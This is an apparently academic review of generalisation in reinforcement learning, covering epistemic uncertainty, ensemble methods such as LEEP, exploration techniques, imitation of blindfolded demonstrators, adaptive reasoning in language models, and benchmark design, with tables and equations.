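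The algorithm begins by bootstrapping, which means drawing levels at random from the training set, with replacement, to make a new set for each policy. If each set consists of 200 draws from 200 levels, it contains about 127 different levels, some repeated. Policies trained on different sets should all learn the patterns that hold throughout the game but differ in some of the accidental patterns they learn. Their disagreement on a new screen is therefore a rough measure of uncertainty.

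LEEP combines the $n$ policies by taking the highest probability that any of them gives to each action, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi_{\max}(a \mid s) = \frac{\max_i \pi_i(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \max_i \pi_i(a' \mid s)}.$$

Suppose the only actions are left and right, and three of four policies go left with probability 0.9 while the fourth goes right with probability 0.9. Averaging the policies would give left a probability of 0.7, but the maximum rule gives each direction 0.5. If all four go left with probability 0.9, the combined policy also goes left with probability 0.9. The rule adds randomness only where the policies disagree, and it keeps any action that at least one of them favours.

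During training, each policy minimises the usual PPO loss plus a penalty for differing from the combined policy:

$$L(\pi_i) = L_{\text{PPO}}(\pi_i) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_{\max}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big].$$

Each policy trains only on its own levels, so the penalty discourages it from relying on a trick that works on those levels but that the other policies have not learned. After training, the agent acts according to $\pi_{\max}$.

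A lower bound on the combined policy's return motivates the penalty. If $M_i$ is the environment that the $i$th set of levels represents and $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in absolute value, any memoryless policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} J_{M_i}(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} J_{M_i}(\pi_i) - \frac{\sqrt{2}\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2\, n}\sum_{i} \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)}\Big],$$

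where the states $s$ are those that $\pi_i$ visits in $M_i$. A single policy therefore does well across the sampled environments if it closely imitates policies that each do well in their own. With a strong enough penalty of this form, training the policies together would produce the best memoryless policy for the sampled environments, provided that the optimisation is perfect.

The bound explains the design but gives little information about actual scores. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $r_{\max} = 1$, it subtracts about 14,000 times the average square root of the KL divergence, while no return can exceed 100. Rahme presents it as an illustration, not as the tightest possible bound. LEEP also omits the square root and estimates the penalty one step at a time, a shortcut that tends to improve training.

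### What LEEP achieved on Procgen

Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP in 2021 on Maze, Heist, BigFish and Dodgeball, four Procgen games in which earlier studies had found large generalisation gaps. They used the easy setting with 200 training levels. They compared four linked policies with one PPO policy that also had an entropy bonus, and gave both methods the same total number of environment steps. The table gives Rahme's figures for average test return after 25 million steps, with the spread between runs where the thesis reports it.

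| Method | Maze | Heist | BigFish | Dodgeball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.11 ± 0.24 | 2.84 ± 0.46 | 3.89 ± 1.64 | 1.68 ± 0.33 |
| PPO with a recurrent level encoder | 5.25 ± 0.5 | 2.83 ± 1.04 | 2.74 ± 1.1 | 1.57 ± 0.3 |
| LEEP without the penalty | 5.78 | 3.3 | 1.57 | 0.65 |
| LEEP | 6.53 ± 0.12 | 3.73 ± 0.45 | 4.16 ± 0.42 | 1.69 ± 0.18 |

LEEP was clearly better in Maze and probably better in Heist. The methods were about equal in BigFish and Dodgeball at this point, although LEEP's runs varied less in BigFish. In the paper's training curves, LEEP was also ahead in Dodgeball by 50 million steps. Its generalisation gap was smaller than PPO's in all four games, and its training returns were at least as high.

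When PPO was trained on only 50 Maze levels, its test return fell during training and ended below that of the untrained, random policy. LEEP avoided this decline. As expected from the guessing game, a policy that learns to act confidently on the wrong features can therefore do worse than an untrained one.

In Maze and Heist, about half of LEEP's improvement over PPO remained without the penalty, so that half came from using several policies. In BigFish and Dodgeball, the policies trained without the penalty scored less than half as much as PPO, probably because each had only a quarter of the training data. Adding the penalty raised their scores to about PPO's level, so much of the penalty's benefit in these games may have come from letting the policies learn from one another.

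Rahme found that penalty strengths between 1 and 10 worked best overall, while a strength of 100 removed the gain in Maze. With the same number of updates per policy, the test return in Maze rose from 5.11 with one policy to 5.85 with two, 6.53 with four and 6.91 with eight. Averaging the four policies worked less well than the maximum rule. Distral, an older method for learning several tasks at once that also penalises disagreement between policies, sped up learning on the training levels but did not improve generalisation as LEEP did.

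The recurrent encoder tested whether memory alone would help. It read the episode so far and learned to predict which training level the agent was in. The policy received the encoder's internal features as an extra input. The encoder identified the training level more than 99% of the time, but test returns did not improve. Rahme explains that the training levels were already fully observable, so the agent had no uncertainty to learn from. Memory can help on new levels only if it is trained on a problem that includes the uncertainty the agent will face there. The experiment is limited evidence against memory in general, because identifying the training level has no obvious use in a level outside the training set.

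LEEP's policies have no memory and choose actions from the current observation alone. In the guessing game, they can approximate the randomised solution but cannot rule out guesses that have already failed. LEEP's success on Procgen therefore supports the idea that randomness should reflect uncertainty, but it does not test the stronger prediction about adaptive policies.

Better features produced much larger gains in some of the same games. In BigFish, CLOP and IDAAC both scored above 18, while LEEP scored 4.16, although all three used the same number of levels and training steps. In Maze, LEEP scored 6.53, higher than CLOP's 5.9 and IDAAC's 5.6. These scores come from different code, but the contrast makes sense. An agent can recover from a wrong turn in a maze, but a collision with a larger fish in BigFish ends the episode, so the agent often can't try again.

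The epistemic POMDP may also help explain why some of the feature methods work. Rahme points out that entropy bonuses, domain randomisation and information bottlenecks all add noise to what the agent sees or does in training, which makes the training problem partially observable. For instance, an agent with IBAC's noisy encoding has to choose actions that still work when its picture of the level is imprecise. This explanation is tentative because the noise need not match what the agent is uncertain about.

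### Where the argument depends on the prior

Test return equals return in the epistemic POMDP if the prior is right, but nobody knows how to write down a realistic prior over video games or camera images. In practice, the network's architecture and the training method take the place of the prior, because they determine how the agent generalises beyond its data. Designers have to test the agent on levels held out from training, because performance on the training levels doesn't measure how often the agent will misread new ones.

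A wrong belief lowers the agent's score even if the agent adapts. Suppose the robot thinks it reads 95% of new floors correctly, but the true figure is 80%. It goes slow whenever a floor looks shiny, when it should test the floor instead. It averages 5.08 points instead of 5.40. This is worse than it would do by ignoring the camera, but better than the 4 points it would get by committing to every reading.

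Four policies are also a crude approximation of a posterior, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge. Bootstrapping only resamples the levels the designer already has. If every training level has the same misleading scenery, all four policies may learn to rely on it, and their agreement will look like certainty. The maximum rule also ignores how many policies favour an action. In the guessing game, if three policies gave "T-shirt" a probability of 100% and one gave "coat" 100%, the maximum rule would give the two labels equal probability, while the square-root rule would give "T-shirt" 63%.

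Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, apply the epistemic POMDP to agents that learn only from recorded data, where the uncertainty concerns states and actions missing from the data. They train a group of models to predict rewards and next states, treat each model as equally likely, and train an adaptive policy to maximise its average return across them. In a simple test with two slot machines, where the data covered only one, the models' predictions were similar for that machine but varied widely for the other. No data constrained the predictions for the second machine, so their spread reflected how the networks were built and initialised.

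Many methods for recorded data instead plan for the worst case among the plausible models, or penalise actions whose results are uncertain. With a large enough penalty, an agent never tries the second machine, however well it pays. Ni and colleagues' agent tries it briefly, which loses a little if the machine is worse and gains a lot if it is better. The choice between the two approaches depends on the designer's aims, as it did for the delivery robot.

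The uncertainty does not affect what the agent should do if all the plausible environments share an optimal action in every state. This is the earlier test for whether an observation determines the best action, applied to plausible environments instead of contexts. When the condition holds, a single memoryless policy is optimal in all of them, and ordinary training methods can find it. More training levels rule out more environments, which makes the condition easier to meet. This is consistent with the gap on Procgen closing as Cobbe and colleagues added levels.

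The condition has to hold for unlikely environments as well as likely ones. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy can be optimal in most of the plausible environments and still generalise badly. For example, a policy that earns 1 point in 99% of them and loses 200 in the rest averages $-1.01$, which is worse than a safe action that always scores 0.

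## Exploring and adapting at test time: evidence from games, robots and language models

LEEP handles an unfamiliar screen by acting more randomly where its policies disagree, but searching at random is slow. An agent at the closed end of a corridor can reach an exit 10 cells away in 10 steps if it keeps walking forwards, but needs roughly 100 steps on average if it moves forwards or backwards at random. Several groups have therefore trained agents to explore deliberately.

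Exploring during training shows an agent more situations, which can improve its features and teach it how to act in places off its usual route. Exploring during a test episode gives the agent evidence about the level it is in, so it can recover if it has misread the level. Both can raise test scores, but only exploring during the test episode is a way of handling uncertainty.

### Exploring more during training

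Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of exploration in a 5-by-5 grid. Their agents stored a separate value for every cell and action, so they had no features to learn. In training, an agent always started in one corner and had to reach an adjacent corner. In the test, it started in the corner diagonally opposite the goal.

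One agent usually took the action it rated highest and sometimes took a random one. The other chose the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated return, $t$ is the number of steps so far, $N(s,a)$ counts how often the agent has tried the action in that cell, and $c$ sets the size of the bonus for rarely tried actions. Both agents quickly mastered the training route. From the new corner, the agent with the bonus reliably found an optimal route, while the other did much worse and varied widely between runs. The weaker agent had not misread anything, and the grid had no hidden physics. It had just not learned enough about cells that were off its training route.

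Counting visits does not work for images, because the same screen rarely appears twice. Jiang and colleagues' method for games, Exploration via Distributional Ensemble (EDE), instead trains several networks to predict the distribution of returns after each action. If $\theta_{ij}$ is network $i$'s estimate of the $j$th quantile of that distribution, EDE computes

$$\sigma^2_{\text{epi}} = \mathbb{E}_j\big[\mathrm{Var}_i(\theta_{ij})\big], \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{ale}} = \mathrm{Var}_j\big[\mathbb{E}_i(\theta_{ij})\big].$$

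The epistemic part, $\sigma^2_{\text{epi}}$, measures disagreement between networks. The aleatoric part, $\sigma^2_{\text{ale}}$, measures variation in the returns themselves, which more data cannot remove. If two networks both predict that the return will be 6 or 8 with equal probability, the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 1. If one network predicts 6 with certainty and the other predicts 8 with certainty, the epistemic part is 1 and the aleatoric part is 0, and EDE encourages the agent to try the action.

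This keeps the agent from returning endlessly to screens like the opening of Ninja, whose value depends on the length of the level, which the screen does not show. Uncertainty about friction would also count as aleatoric. EDE therefore helps an agent choose what to practise in training, but it does not train a robot to test the friction of a new floor. Jiang and colleagues report that EDE was the first method based on value estimates to achieve state-of-the-art results on both Procgen and Crafter, another benchmark with generated worlds.

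### Test states that training can and cannot reach

In the grid, the agent could have walked to the test corner during training. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, call a state like this reachable, because some sequence of actions leads to it from a starting state used in training. States in a level with a new background colour are unreachable, because no action in the training levels changes the background.

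If a policy is optimal in every reachable state, it is also optimal in any test that starts from one, because its actions can only lead to other reachable states. An agent that had memorised the right action for each reachable state would do equally well, so success on such a test is arguably not generalisation. The policy may not be optimal in a test that starts from an unreachable state.

Weltevrede and colleagues trained agents from 40 starting positions in small worlds of four rooms. Agents that explored for longer did better from new positions that they could have reached during training, and in rooms with a new layout that they could not have reached. After examining the networks' internal features, the researchers concluded that better features were probably responsible.

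*Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation using a cross-shaped grid. The agent starts at the end of one arm and has to reach the centre. In training, the background colour depends on the starting arm, so an agent that takes the shortest path could learn "if the background is red, go down". But extra passages connect the ends of the arms, and an agent that wanders through them sees a red background in all four arms. The correct action differs between arms, so the agent has to learn to ignore the colour. Exploration works like image augmentation, except that the designer does not have to know which edits leave the correct action unchanged.

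The Explore-Go method begins each training episode with a random number of exploratory steps, up to a maximum $K$. The agent then tries to solve the task from wherever it ends up, and learns only from this later part of the episode. On the cross, with $K = 8$, the Explore-Go agent learned more slowly than one trained with plain PPO but did significantly better with unseen colours.

On Procgen, with $K = 200$ and five runs per game, Explore-Go made no clear difference in 11 of the 16 games. It may have helped in BigFish, Plunder and StarPilot, and may have hurt slightly in Chaser and Ninja. In the three games where it seemed to help, other objects move by themselves, so the screen changes even if the agent hardly moves. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that their exploring agent did not explore very well. The exploratory steps also use up part of the training budget, although the main agent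 learns nothing from them.

*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024), a later paper on Explore-Go, attributes part of the method's benefit in unreachable contexts to better features, and identifies inaccurate learning targets as another problem. In these contexts, then, exploring during training mainly improves features. It may not make the agent any better at noticing and correcting a mistake during a test episode.

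### Exploring when the policies disagree

Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, question whether ignoring irrelevant details is enough for generalisation. They hid the walls and the goal in the images of Procgen's Maze, which left almost nothing to distract the agent. A recurrent agent trained on 128 of these mazes solved 85% of them, but in new mazes it did about as well as a random policy. An agent can work out which training maze it is in by bumping into walls, but this does not help in a maze it has never seen.

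Zisselman and colleagues looked for behaviour that would be harder to memorise. They ignored the game's reward and trained agents to visit as many different states as possible, using the reward

$$r_t = \log \big\| s_t - s_t^{k\text{-NN}} \big\|,$$

where $s_t$ is a shrunken copy of the current image and $s_t^{k\text{-NN}}$ is its $k$th closest match among earlier images in the same episode. The agent therefore earns more when the screen looks unlike what it has already seen. These agents had memory, which helps them avoid going back over the same ground. The table compares the generalisation gaps of agents trained on 200 levels with each kind of reward.

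| Game | Rewarded for exploring | Rewarded for the game's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.7% | 38.8% |
| Jumper | 8.5% | 27.5% |
| Miner | 4.3% | 13.1% |

The agents' training scores were close to those of hand-designed explorers, such as one that follows the wall in Maze, so the small gap does not simply reflect bad exploration everywhere. The difference is probably because the route to the goal changes from maze to maze, while a good way of searching works in all of them. Adding memory to the agents that pursued the game's goal made them perform worse.

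The full method, ExpGen, combines an exploring policy with an ensemble of policies trained on the game's reward. If the ensemble agrees on an action in a test level, the agent takes it. Otherwise the exploring policy acts until the agent reaches a place where the ensemble agrees again. The method needs the ensemble as well as the exploring policy, because the exploring policy learns to avoid the goal, where the episode would end and the agent could visit no more new states.

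With 200 training levels, ExpGen solved 83% of new levels in Maze and 74% in Heist. The previous best method solved 66% in Maze. Since LEEP also responds to disagreement within an ensemble, its lower score in Maze suggests that deliberate exploration works better than extra randomness. However, Zisselman and colleagues got the best results across all of Procgen by combining ExpGen with IDAAC, which improves features. This would be expected if Procgen poses both problems, with exploration helping most in mazes and better features helping most in games like BigFish.

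The success rates do not reflect how much time an agent spends exploring. An agent that searches half the maze before finding the goal scores the same as one that walks straight there, as long as it finishes in time. Exploration can also be dangerous. In BigFish, an exploring policy has an incentive to avoid fatal collisions, because a longer episode gives it more to explore, but it can only avoid larger fish if it recognises them. If new artwork prevents this, switching to exploration could cause a collision. A robot that can damage itself without ending the episode would lack this incentive unless its designer added a penalty for damage.

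### Learning from blindfolded demonstrators

Agents can also learn to explore by imitation. In behavioural cloning, a network learns to predict what a demonstrator did in each situation, without receiving any reward. Demonstrators usually know the task well and go straight to the goal, so recordings of them contain little exploration.

In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025), twenty volunteers played 200 levels each of Procgen's Maze and Heist, once with the whole screen visible and once with only a small area around their character visible. The recordings always contained the full image, so the policies cloned from both sets of demonstrations learned from the same kind of input. They also had the same recurrent architecture, but one group imitated people who had to search.

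Both kinds of clone scored close to the maximum on the training levels. On new levels, the clones of blindfolded players improved during training, while the other clones' scores fell slightly. Another experiment used 100 training levels of Maze, where the maximum score is 10. The last row comes from an earlier study that cloned a PPO agent on 200 levels.

| Demonstrations | Number | Total steps | Score on new levels |
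|---|---|---|---|
| Players with full view | 2,000 | 57,166 | 3.35 |
| Players with full view, more data | 4,608 | 115,290 | 3.65 |
| Blindfolded players | 2,000 | 103,238 | 6.37 |
| PPO agent | 15,385 | 1,000,000 | 4.46 |

Blindfolded players took 52 steps on average to finish a level, compared with 29 for players who could see everything, so their demonstrations contained more data. The extra data does not explain the result, however, because doubling the number of ordinary demonstrations barely raised the score.

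The researchers then tested the idea on a real robot arm that had to insert pegs of ten shapes into matching holes. They recorded demonstrations by operating the arm while watching its camera images. For the blindfolded demonstrations, software masked the shape of the hole, so the operator had to turn the peg and feel for the fit. These demonstrations were longer for all five training shapes, averaging 74 to 194 steps instead of 61 to 97. Clones of the blindfolded operators did better on every shape, whether they were trained on two, three, four or five shapes.

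Another version used random noise on the operator's images instead of the mask. The table shows success rates on a plus and an ellipse after training on a square and a star.

| Operator's view | Demonstrations | Square | Star | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Noise up to 100 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Noise up to 170 | 95% | 92% | 71% | 58% | 62% |
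| Noise up to 200 | 58% | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole masked | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

Moderate noise helped a great deal. With the heaviest noise, the operators failed in 42% of attempts, and the clones lost much of the benefit. A designer therefore has to find a blindfold that makes operators search without making them fail too often, and the right one may differ from task to task.

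The theory behind the method bounds how much return the clone loses compared with the best policy for each task:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi})\big] \lesssim RH\left(\mathcal{E}_{\text{gen}} + \mathcal{E}_{\text{opt}} + \sqrt{\frac{I\,|A|\log(|A|/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{\log(|\Pi|\,m/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

Here, $R$ is the largest possible return and $H$ is the length of an episode. $\mathcal{E}_{\text{gen}}$ is how often the demonstrator departs from the optimal action, and $\mathcal{E}_{\text{opt}}$ is how often the clone departs from its training demonstrations. The data consist of $n$ demonstrations for each of $m$ tasks, and $|A|$ and $|\Pi|$ are the numbers of available actions and candidate policies. The bound holds with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$. The important quantity is $I$, the mutual information between the task and the demonstrator's internal representation of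 it. Cutting $I$ to a quarter halves the square-root term, as would collecting demonstrations of four times as many tasks.

A blindfold lowers $I$ but can raise $\mathcal{E}_{\text{gen}}$, because a demonstrator who has to search makes detours. Zisselman and colleagues argue that $\mathcal{E}_{\text{gen}}$ can still be zero when the only reward is for finishing, since a slow route then receives the same reward as a fast one. The theory therefore does not penalise longer episodes, although time often matters to a robot's owner. The bound also assumes a finite set of actions, so it does not cover the robot arm, whose movements are continuous.

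The experiments do not fully separate the two benefits of exploration. The clones have memory, so they may have learned to search when the first attempt fails. But blindfolded demonstrations also visit more positions, which gives the network more varied training data. Masking the hole raised the robot's success on the square, a training shape, from 71% to 96%, which suggests that this variety matters too. The researchers attribute the gain on training shapes to robustness against changes in lighting and errors in control. Cloning the same demonstrations with a memoryless network would help show how much of the improvement on new shapes depends on adapting within the episode.

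### Reflection in language models

Language models that solve mathematical problems often write out their reasoning, and sometimes go back to correct an earlier step. *Beyond Markovian* treats this reflection as exploration by a Bayes-adaptive agent. Its theorem on the advantage of adaptive policies uses a binary tree that is $T$ steps deep and has $2^{T}$ end points. One end point, chosen at random, gives a reward of 1. After reaching an end point, the agent can return to the top and try again.

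An adaptive policy rules out each end point that gives no reward, so it always succeeds if the episode is long enough to try them all. A memoryless policy that always takes the same path succeeds with probability $2^{-T}$. The proof assigns this success rate to every memoryless policy, which is correct only if the policy gets a single attempt. If it gets more, it can return to the top after each failure and choose its path at random each time. With $T = 10$ and time for 1,024 attempts, this random policy succeeds about 63% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the fixed path and 100% for the adaptive policy. With time for only ten attempts, the random and adaptive policies both succeed about 1% of the time. The exponential advantage is therefore over policies that repeat the same mistake, like the agent that kept giving the same wrong label in the guessing game.

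The training method, Bayes-Adaptive RL for LLM Reasoning (BARL), has the model write several solutions to each problem and collects their final answers. Each answer $y_i$ defines a hypothetical environment $M_i$ in which that answer is correct, and BARL also includes the true answer. It then values a reasoning step $a_t$ by

$$\sum_i Q_{M_i}(s_t, a_t)\;\pi_\theta(y_i \mid s_t)\prod_{t' < t} \exp\big(-\beta\,|r_{t'} - r_{M_i}(s_{t'}, a_{t'})|\big),$$

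up to a constant that makes the weights add up to 1. The first factor is the step's value if $y_i$ is correct, and the second is the probability the model now gives to $y_i$. The product lowers the weight of an answer whose predicted rewards did not match the observed ones. The reward for a step depends on how much it raised the model's probability of giving the true answer.

Suppose the model gives the answer 12 a probability of 0.7 and the answer 15 a probability of 0.3, and the mismatches so far total 2 for 12 and 0 for 15. With $\beta = 1$, the weights become about 0.24 and 0.76, so training now favours steps that would lead to 15.

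A small experiment shows how BARL is meant to work. A network writes a sequence of the digits 0, 1 and 2, and earns a reward when it writes the prompt digit three times in a row. The prompt is 0 or 1 in training and 2 in the test. Ordinary training taught the network to write 000 and 111, which failed in the test. With BARL, the network learned to try a new triplet when earlier ones had earned nothing, and it generalised well. But the designers had included 222 among the hypotheses, so BARL gave credit for trying it even though no training prompt required it. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn to work through a list of possibilities it was trained on, but doesn't show that it can come up with one missing from the list.

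The gains on real mathematical problems were small. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks. GRPO, a common algorithm, compares the rewards of several answers to the same problem. The progress method adds a reward for steps that make the correct answer more likely.

| Model | GRPO | Progress reward | BARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 58.4 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 63.5 | 64.5 | 65.1 |
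| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.9 | 58.7 | 59.3 |

Each figure is an average over three training runs, using the checkpoint with the highest average accuracy. BARL leads the better alternative by 0.4 to 0.7 points. In tests that sampled repeated answers from the smallest model, BARL needed up to 39% fewer tokens (pieces of text) than the progress method and up to 50% fewer than GRPO to reach the same accuracy.

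The original 1.5-billion-parameter model reflected more often than the one trained with BARL, but was less accurate. In another test, a model trained with GRPO and limited to 32 tokens per answer matched the training accuracy of one limited to 1,024, apparently by memorising answers, but did poorly on new problems. The researchers also tried to measure uncertainty with an ensemble of value estimates, as EDE does, but this failed, probably because the ensemble's members shared most of their parameters.

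Like the screen in Maze, a mathematical problem contains everything needed to find the answer, and the model is uncertain because it has not worked the answer out. But an agent that walks into a wall gets evidence from its environment, whereas a model that writes a wrong step usually gets no outside evidence. BARL's rewards depend on the true answer, which is available only in training. At test time, the model has to assess its steps without that answer, so reflection gives it more computation but no new observations. "Memoryless" also has a weaker meaning for language models, because they can normally read everything they have written so far.

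### Questions that depend on earlier answers

The comparison with an unknown floor is closer when a language model has to ask for information. Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *ECHO*, study tasks with a hidden variable, such as a secret number, that the agent must identify by asking questions. They say a policy is belief-agnostic if it uses only the visible state of the task and ignores what earlier answers imply about the hidden variable. For every number of turns $d$, they prove that there is a task in which an adaptive policy always succeeds, while every belief-agnostic policy succeeds with probability at most

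$$2^{1-d}.$$

A simple game shows how such a bound can arise. On the first turn, the agent asks which of two doors is safe. On each later turn, it must choose a door, and if it chooses the safe one, it learns which door to choose next. The doors always look the same, and one wrong choice ends the game. An agent that uses the answers always wins, but one that ignores them has to guess correctly $d - 1$ times in a row. With ten turns, its chance is 1 in 512. Unlike in the tree, choosing at random doesn't help here, because the agent cannot try again.

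The theorem shows that such tasks exist, not that they are common. Nath and colleagues also make a point about training. If the only signal is the total reward for an episode, a useful question and a wasted one get the same credit whenever they occur in the same successful episode. Their method, ECHO, plays several games in parallel and compares the rewards at each turn:

$$\hat{A}_t^{(g)} = \frac{r_t^{(g)} - \mathrm{mean}_j\, r_t^{(j)}}{\mathrm{std}_j\, r_t^{(j)} + \epsilon},$$

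where $r_t^{(g)}$ is the reward at turn $t$ of game $g$, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. In the secret-number game, the main reward is the fraction of remaining candidates that an answer eliminates. Asking whether a number from 1 to 100 is even eliminates half the candidates and earns 0.5. The same question earns nothing if the agent already knows that the number is divisible by 4. The comparison between games is imperfect, since a game with two candidates left offers at most 0.5, while a game with 80 left can offer more.

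| Agent | Found the number | Questions that eliminated nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained on the game | 8.0% | 38.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO | 14.7% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B with ECHO | 45.3% | 18.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, untrained on the game | 43.1% | 25.4% |
| Reference policy that knows the number | 86.2% | 29.6% |

ECHO's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 is within the variation between runs, and only ECHO's model had been trained on the game. The comparison with GRPO is more informative, because both methods used the same model, game and rewards. ECHO also recovered better from mistakes, finding the number in 32% of games after at least one question that eliminated nothing, compared with 9% for GRPO.

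This does not test the $2^{1-d}$ bound, since the model trained with GRPO could read all the earlier answers too. It had not learned to use them well, much as a recurrent game agent can have memory and still learn only to recognise its training levels.

In a second task, a model had to build a structure from the partial descriptions of three other models, and could ask them questions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with ECHO completed more structures than Claude Sonnet 4.6 or 5, though the test set contained only 20 structures. Nath and colleagues caution that their tasks are short, and that the exact belief can be calculated in the secret-number game. In a medical diagnosis or a web search, the possible explanations are harder to list and the sources may be wrong, so it would be much harder to calculate how much each question helped. They also warn that a model trained this way might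 ask people too many questions.

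## Telling which problem a benchmark or a failure poses

When an agent does badly in new environments, its developer needs to know what kind of failure this is, because memory helps with some failures and better features help with others. The developer often cannot tell from the benchmark score, because many benchmarks change several things at once between training and testing.

### What existing benchmarks vary

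In the 2023 version of their survey, Kirk and colleagues describe 55 environments for testing generalisation and record which parts of the problem each one varies.

| What varies | Environments | Share | Environments that vary nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state, including the layout | 42 | 76% | 9 |
| Observation | 29 | 53% | 10 |
| Reward | 20 | 36% | 0 |
| Dynamics | 19 | 35% | 1 |

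RWRL, a suite of continuous-control tasks, is the one environment that varies only the dynamics. Changes to layout and appearance are more common because rearranging or recolouring objects is easier to program than a simulator with adjustable physics. Varying the rewards also takes more work, because the agent then needs information about its goal.

These categories do not match the two problems exactly. A new layout is usually visible, so it mostly tests feature robustness. New dynamics pose an uncertainty problem only if the observation omits the changed parameter and the parameter affects the best action. Therefore, at most 19 of the 55 environments can test how an agent copes with hidden physics.

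### Why a single seed hides the cause

In 21 of the 55 environments, a random seed determines at least some of the variation. In Procgen, it determines all of it. New Procgen levels differ from the training levels in layout, artwork and the placement of enemies. If an agent fails on 30 of 100 new levels, we can't tell from the seeds which difference mattered, because levels with consecutive seeds are no more alike than any other two levels.

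An experimenter who controls only the seed can decide how many levels to train on, but little else. They cannot replay a failed level with a familiar background to check whether the background caused the failure. Levels also vary in difficulty, and *C-Procgen* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2023) shows that some levels in Procgen's easy mode are harder than some in its hard mode. Low scores on a few unusually hard test levels can therefore look like a failure to generalise.

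Separate controls also allow more precise tests. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, some training environments have friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity fixed at 1, while others have gravity between 0.5 and 1 with friction fixed at 1. A test with both at 0.5 uses values seen in training but in a new combination, while a test with friction at 1.1 and gravity at 1.5 uses values outside the training ranges. A seed-based benchmark would average the results of both kinds of test together.

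Random generation is still useful, because nobody can design thousands of layouts by hand. Kirk and colleagues recommend combining it with direct control over the factors under study. In Obstacle Tower, for example, a program generates the floor plans while the experimenter chooses the visual theme.

### Environments with separate controls

CARL, the benchmark library that accompanies *Contextualize Me*, adds adjustable settings to familiar tasks such as CartPole and simulated walking. Of its 145 settings, 99% affect the dynamics and 4% affect the reward. The experimenter can show these values to the agent or hide them, and so can test the same physics with and without uncertainty.

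Tan and colleagues similarly made more than 200 settings in Procgen's generator adjustable across its 16 games. These include the agent's speed, the rewards, the size of the map and how much of the level the agent can see. Reducing the agent's view can turn a feature problem into an uncertainty problem, because it hides walls that would otherwise be on the screen. Each step of the game takes only about 10% longer than in the original. But the settings they list do not include artwork, and there is no standard test protocol, so results from different groups may not be comparable.

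*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, isolates changes in appearance. It uses a platform game with 93 adjustable parameters to define 34 pairs of training and test settings. The two settings in each pair differ in one aspect of appearance, such as the background or the lighting, but have the same dynamics and rewards.

They also prove that any loss under such a change comes from how the policy responds to the new images. If the visual setting $\xi$ shows state $s$ as image $o$ with probability $O_\xi(o \mid s)$, a memoryless policy $\pi$ acts in that state with probabilities

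$$\pi_\xi(a \mid s) = \sum_o O_\xi(o \mid s)\,\pi(a \mid o).$$

The agent's return in the redrawn game equals the return of $\pi_\xi$ in the underlying game. Suppose the agent jumps at the edge of a pit with probability 0.95 against the training background and 0.4 against a new one. The new background then has the same effect as replacing the agent with one that jumps less often.

The proof does not show that better features could recover the loss. If the new lighting is too dark for the pit to be visible in the image, the agent has an uncertainty problem even though the physics is unchanged. An experimenter can check by training an agent on the dark images. If that agent also fails, the images probably lack the information it needs.

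Changing the background or applying photometric filters, which alter properties such as brightness, often made an agent with a standard convolutional network trained by PPO fail almost completely. Changing the look of the agent's own character did comparatively little harm. In several cases the character kept moving forwards but no longer finished the level. The return partly hid this failure because it also includes reward for progress, so Cherepanov and colleagues report distance travelled and success rate as well.

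### A sequence of comparisons

No single source gives a full procedure for telling the two problems apart. The sequence below combines comparisons that researchers already make.

The floor with unknown grip shows what the comparisons are meant to measure. Over ten steps, a robot that knows the floor averages 6 points, and the best policy without that knowledge averages 5.4. If a trained robot with memory averages 5.0, its shortfall is

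$$6.0 - 5.0 = \underbrace{(6.0 - 5.4)}_{\text{missing information}} + \underbrace{(5.4 - 5.0)}_{\text{imperfect learning}}.$$

More training can recover the 0.4 but not the 0.6. The robot would score exactly 5.0 if, for instance, it wasted its first step going slow before testing the floor. A memoryless robot that averages 1.8 also loses 0.6 to missing information. It loses another 3.4 because it has no memory, and only 0.2 to imperfect learning.

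In a realistic task nobody knows the two best possible scores, so the experimenter has to estimate them by training agents under different conditions.

| Comparison | Result if information is hidden | Result if features are unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Give the policy the true context | Return rises | Little change |
| Add training contexts | Test return levels off below that of an informed agent | Test return keeps rising towards training return |
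| Add memory | Return rises after the first few steps | Little change, unless the agent can recover from a misreading |
| Change appearance, keep physics | Little change | Return falls |
| Change physics, keep appearance | Return falls, but less for an informed agent | Little change |

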